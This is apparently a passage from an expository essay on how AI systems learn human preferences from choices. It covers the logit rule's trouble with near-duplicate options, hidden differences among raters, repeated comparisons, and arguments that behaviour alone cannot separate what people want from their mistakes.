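Under the logit rule, even a long, accurate list of options causes problems if it contains near-copies, because the rule counts each copy as a separate option and overstates the chance that one of them will be chosen. Robots that learn from movement constantly face this "red bus/blue bus" problem. A robot arm can carry a cup across a table along infinitely many paths, and most of them differ from their neighbours by a few millimetres.

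Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. Another group of 37 people had two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there, and 41 per cent of them went left. The logit rule predicts that only 23 per cent would. Bobu and colleagues propose a version of the rule that divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are, and it predicts that 47.5 per cent would still go left. The group was too small to show that this prediction is exactly right, but the result clearly counts against the logit rule.

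A robot that uses the wrong rule also draws the wrong conclusions. Suppose it is deciding whether someone prefers the left or the right, and assumes that every route on the preferred side has four times the weight of a route on the other. These are the odds it should give after one choice, according to the logit rule:

| Menu | Person goes left | Person takes one of the routes on the right |
|---|---|---|
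| One route on each side | 4 to 1 for "prefers left" | 4 to 1 for "prefers right" |
| One on the left, three on the right | 7.4 to 1 for "prefers left" | 2.2 to 1 for "prefers right" |

If the extra routes are just copies, the robot learns too much from a choice of the left and too little from a choice of the right. When a real robot arm could consider only a small sample of paths, Bobu and colleagues found that their correction made its inferences from a single demonstration more consistent in most tests. But when they pooled demonstrations from 12 people, the logit rule was more consistent. Like the nested logit model, their method needs someone to decide what makes two options similar.

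### People with hidden differences

Comparisons between two answers would avoid the problem of copies if everyone had the same Luce weights. But the people who compare a chatbot's answers want different things, and developers usually pool their picks without recording who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the picks but is missing from the data "hidden context". They prove that the fitted rewards rank the answers by their average chance of winning, a Borda-style score, when all pairs come up equally often.

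In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a numerical example of a similar case. Seventy per cent of people gain 1 from an option and the rest lose a larger amount. If they lose 10, the average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Under the logit rule, the first group picks the option over an alternative worth 0 about 73 per cent of the time, and the second group almost never does. The option therefore gets about 0.7 × 0.73 = 51 per cent of the picks, so its inferred reward is positive. Its share would still be about 51 per cent if the second group lost a million.

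One might blame majority rule for this, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose ten students value three answers to a homework question as follows, and always pick the one they value more:

| | Full solution | Hint | Link to a textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five students | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| One student | 10 | 0 | 1 |
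| Four students | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average chance of winning | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Six out of ten students prefer the full solution to each of the other answers, and its average value is more than four times that of the hint. The hint still gets the highest reward because students choose it over the link nine times out of ten.

The ranking matches average utility under some conditions, such as when the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Small lapses of attention might act this way, but family income does not.

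Siththaranjan and colleagues also examined a public set of comparisons in which some people had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward functions on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward function trained only on the harmlessness picks scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 per cent of these prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for one trained on both sets of picks. They then fitted a range of possible rewards to each answer instead of a single number, and ranked answers by the low end of their range. This cut the 25.1 per cent to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions, with a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

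An option's average chance of winning depends on which rivals are in the data, so near-copies matter again. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) showed this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, using answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of reader, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the original answers, the standard method gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. When the researchers added near-copies of some answers, descriptions of art came first, although the readers' tastes hadn't changed.

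Their remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. They prove that this keeps the rewards stable when someone adds a near-copy, and in the Paris test the rewards barely moved. They don't claim to know how common the problem is in real training data. The method also still doesn't capture how strongly a minority feels, because it changes only how much each comparison counts.

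### Asking the same person again

More data of the same kind can't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two people and two options, any estimate of the average reward can be wrong by any amount.

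Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what would help. Suppose 100 people compare two answers and split 50–50. Like the 100 people at breakfast, they may all be wavering or may fall into firm camps. But there is also a third possibility, that nobody has a preference and they tossed a coin because the form required an answer. In percentages, the three cases differ like this:

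| | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Two firm camps | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| No preference | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Anonymous forced choices show only how often each option is chosen. A split could mean that individuals waver, that two camps have a lasting disagreement, or that people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that separating all three cases requires both repeated questions, which measure how much of the disagreement is lasting, and an option to decline, which measures how many people have no preference. The distinction matters because a developer might average out the wavering, build different versions for two camps, or ask a better question if nobody has a view.

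Repeated questions can also recover average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each person follows the logit rule with a known noise level, and that utilities lie within a known range. Someone's own choice frequency then shows how strongly they feel. In one of their methods, a person who picks an option W times out of d gets a score of

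H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0.

With five picks, someone who takes the option every time scores 2.28, and someone who takes it four times scores 1.08. When 70 per cent of people gain 1 and the rest lose 10, the option's average score is about +0.02 with one pick per person and −0.03 with five. The five-pick average has the right sign, but measuring such a small average reliably would take a great many people.

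The number of repeats per person doesn't have to be large. With a simple average of the standard estimates, telling two options apart can take a hundred times as many repeats per person when their average utilities are ten times closer together. Aiyer and Shao's better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats for the same tenfold narrowing, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. But current data rarely includes any repeats. In January 2024, a popular website for comparing chatbots had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also assumes that a person's repeated picks are independent, which is doubtful when people remember their last answer or change it on purpose.

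### Wanting something or making a mistake

A program can't recover a unique reward even from a complete record of what one person would do in every situation. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour doesn't show whether the person gets a bonus for reaching a place and loses the same amount on leaving it. Someone who walks through the kitchen to the front door every morning may get 5 points for entering the kitchen and lose 5 for leaving it, or get nothing for either. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the house stays the same, because a robot would plan the same routes with either reward.

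The person's mistakes cause a more serious problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, with a suitable reward, a standard model based on the logit rule can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. So a perfect fit doesn't show that the inferred reward is the person's own.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a general argument. They describe a person by a pair consisting of a reward function and a decision procedure, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Take someone who has tea every morning when coffee is also available:

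| Decision procedure | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful robot would make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks what they want most | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks what they want least | 0 | 1 | Coffee |
| Makes tea, whatever they want | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three pairs predict the same choices. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a strange enough decision procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a robot decides to do, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

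Scientists usually deal with strange hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour.
2. A few extra lines turn such a description into a useless pair. One such pair has a person who acts the same way whatever they want. Another has a person who never makes mistakes and wants exactly what they do.
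3. A realistic pair also has to describe human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair has to include the size of such effects, and also has to settle which choices count as errors.
4. The realistic pair is therefore probably longer than the useless ones, and a program that prefers short descriptions will reject it.

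Simplicity doesn't even distinguish a realistic account of a person's preferences and decision-making from its exact opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and systematically fails to get it. Reversing both parts adds only a few characters to the program that describes them.

The first two steps are close to a proof, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that realistic pairs are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, and that philosophers and economists have failed for centuries to find a simple rule for separating desires from errors.

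In physics this kind of ambiguity wouldn't matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two, points out that physicists can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions. But a robot has to decide what to make for breakfast, and its decision depends on which pair in the table it uses.

### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. People judge each other's desires and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

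It isn't obvious which assumptions to choose. Suppose we assume that people usually get what they want more often than they would by chance. That rules out the interpretation that someone who always makes tea wants coffee, but it still allows the interpretation that people never make mistakes, which implies that someone who drank petrol with tonic wanted to. To rule that out too, we have to assume something about what kinds of mistake people make.

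Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Someone who goes by habit saves the effort of planning, and someone who overlooks the cheap peanuts saves the effort of searching every shelf. This assumption predicts particular errors, gives more weight to choices that people thought about for longer, and rules out someone who carefully pursues the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which the biases were useful in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and wrongly assumed that people's goals match what evolution selects for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal doesn't need that assumption, but an analyst still has to decide how demanding thinking is for a given person, and almost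 any choice looks sensible if thinking is assumed to be demanding enough.

Other researchers try to model particular errors, such as misjudging how the world works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that this work treats a person's way of acting as fixed, and instead models someone who is still learning what to do. A newcomer to a city who takes slow routes in the first week and faster ones later probably wanted to save time all along, but a program that averaged all the trips together might miss this.

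A program can also use evidence from outside the choice. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Suppose earlier evidence makes it 99 per cent likely that he hates anchovies. If he hates them, he takes a tin by mistake 2 per cent of the time, and if he likes them, he takes one half the time. The weights are then 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for a mistake and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for liking anchovies, so there is about an 80 per cent chance that he made a mistake.

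This seems the right way to treat Ben, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. The earlier evidence was also behaviour, perhaps Ben saying "I hate anchovies" or pulling a face. It counts as evidence of dislike only if people usually mean what they say. Someone who always said the opposite of what they wanted would have said the same thing if they loved anchovies. So engineers can't avoid making assumptions about human error. A program that uses the logit rule already assumes that people err at random and err less when more is at stake. That assumption can fail badly, as it did for the shopper who overlooked the peanuts.

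### Outcomes that nobody has chosen

Even if a program interpreted every past choice correctly, those choices wouldn't cover most outcomes. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to run away from one. He calls this the value generalisation problem. It gets worse as machines become more capable, because they can bring about more outcomes that nobody has had to choose between.

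Statistics can fill some of the gaps in choice data. Spotify, for example, predicts which unfamiliar bands someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners. But this doesn't work for events without precedent, and even for familiar things, fitted rewards can mislead when they are used for comparisons the data doesn't cover. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of people who compare poems with poems and computer code with code, but never a poem with code. The fitted rewards will still include a number for each poem and each program, but it is meaningless to compare a poem's number with a program's.

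De Font-Reaulx's solution uses the fact that people want many things for the sake of others. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. If having flu is worth −10 to her, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 per cent to 10, then being vaccinated is worth

(0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2.

A program that records only that a woman chose to be vaccinated might conclude that she likes injections. A program that also models her reason, protecting her health, can predict that she would take an equally effective tablet instead and would skip the vaccine if she were already immune. It can also infer that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a sting would damage their health.

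This approach requires knowing a person's basic values and beliefs, but separating values from beliefs was the original problem. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when the beliefs are false. If someone smokes only because they think it is harmless, it isn't clear whether a machine should help them get cigarettes.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Miriam's example suggests that the reasons behind a choice are more useful than the choice itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that engineers shouldn't treat preferences as the thing to learn. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. It leaves out whether the person finds that option kinder, funnier or healthier, and those judgements would guide them in a new situation.

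They also think rewards are too simple to represent what people care about. The usual method gives each moment a reward and adds up the rewards, but whether someone has kept a promise depends on what they said last week. A program could handle this by including every relevant past event in its description of the present, but someone would have to know in advance which events were relevant.

Another objection is that some options can't be ranked. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy where they risk poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom may prefer neither, without considering the two equally good. Like the child with the bicycle and the pony, they could still hesitate if one option became slightly better. A forced choice makes them pick one anyway, and if picks split 50–50, the logit rule assigns both options equal rewards. Letting people decline, as Saravanan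 and colleagues recommend, would show that something was wrong, but not whether the options were equally good or impossible to compare.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps, in which a person judges the options by several standards, weighs those judgements against one another as far as possible, and then acts. They also propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of aiming to satisfy a user's preferences or everyone's combined. The people the system affects should agree on those standards. A good assistant, for example, wouldn't help a user to harm someone, however strongly the user preferred it.

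The case against relying on preferences alone is strong, especially for systems that serve many people. But a good assistant still needs some way to learn from choices whether its user wants tea or coffee. The people who set the standards for these systems will also disagree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer negotiation to adding up those people's preferences, but when negotiations fail, people usually vote. Someone then has to decide which proposals go on the ballot, and adding a near-copy of one could change the result.
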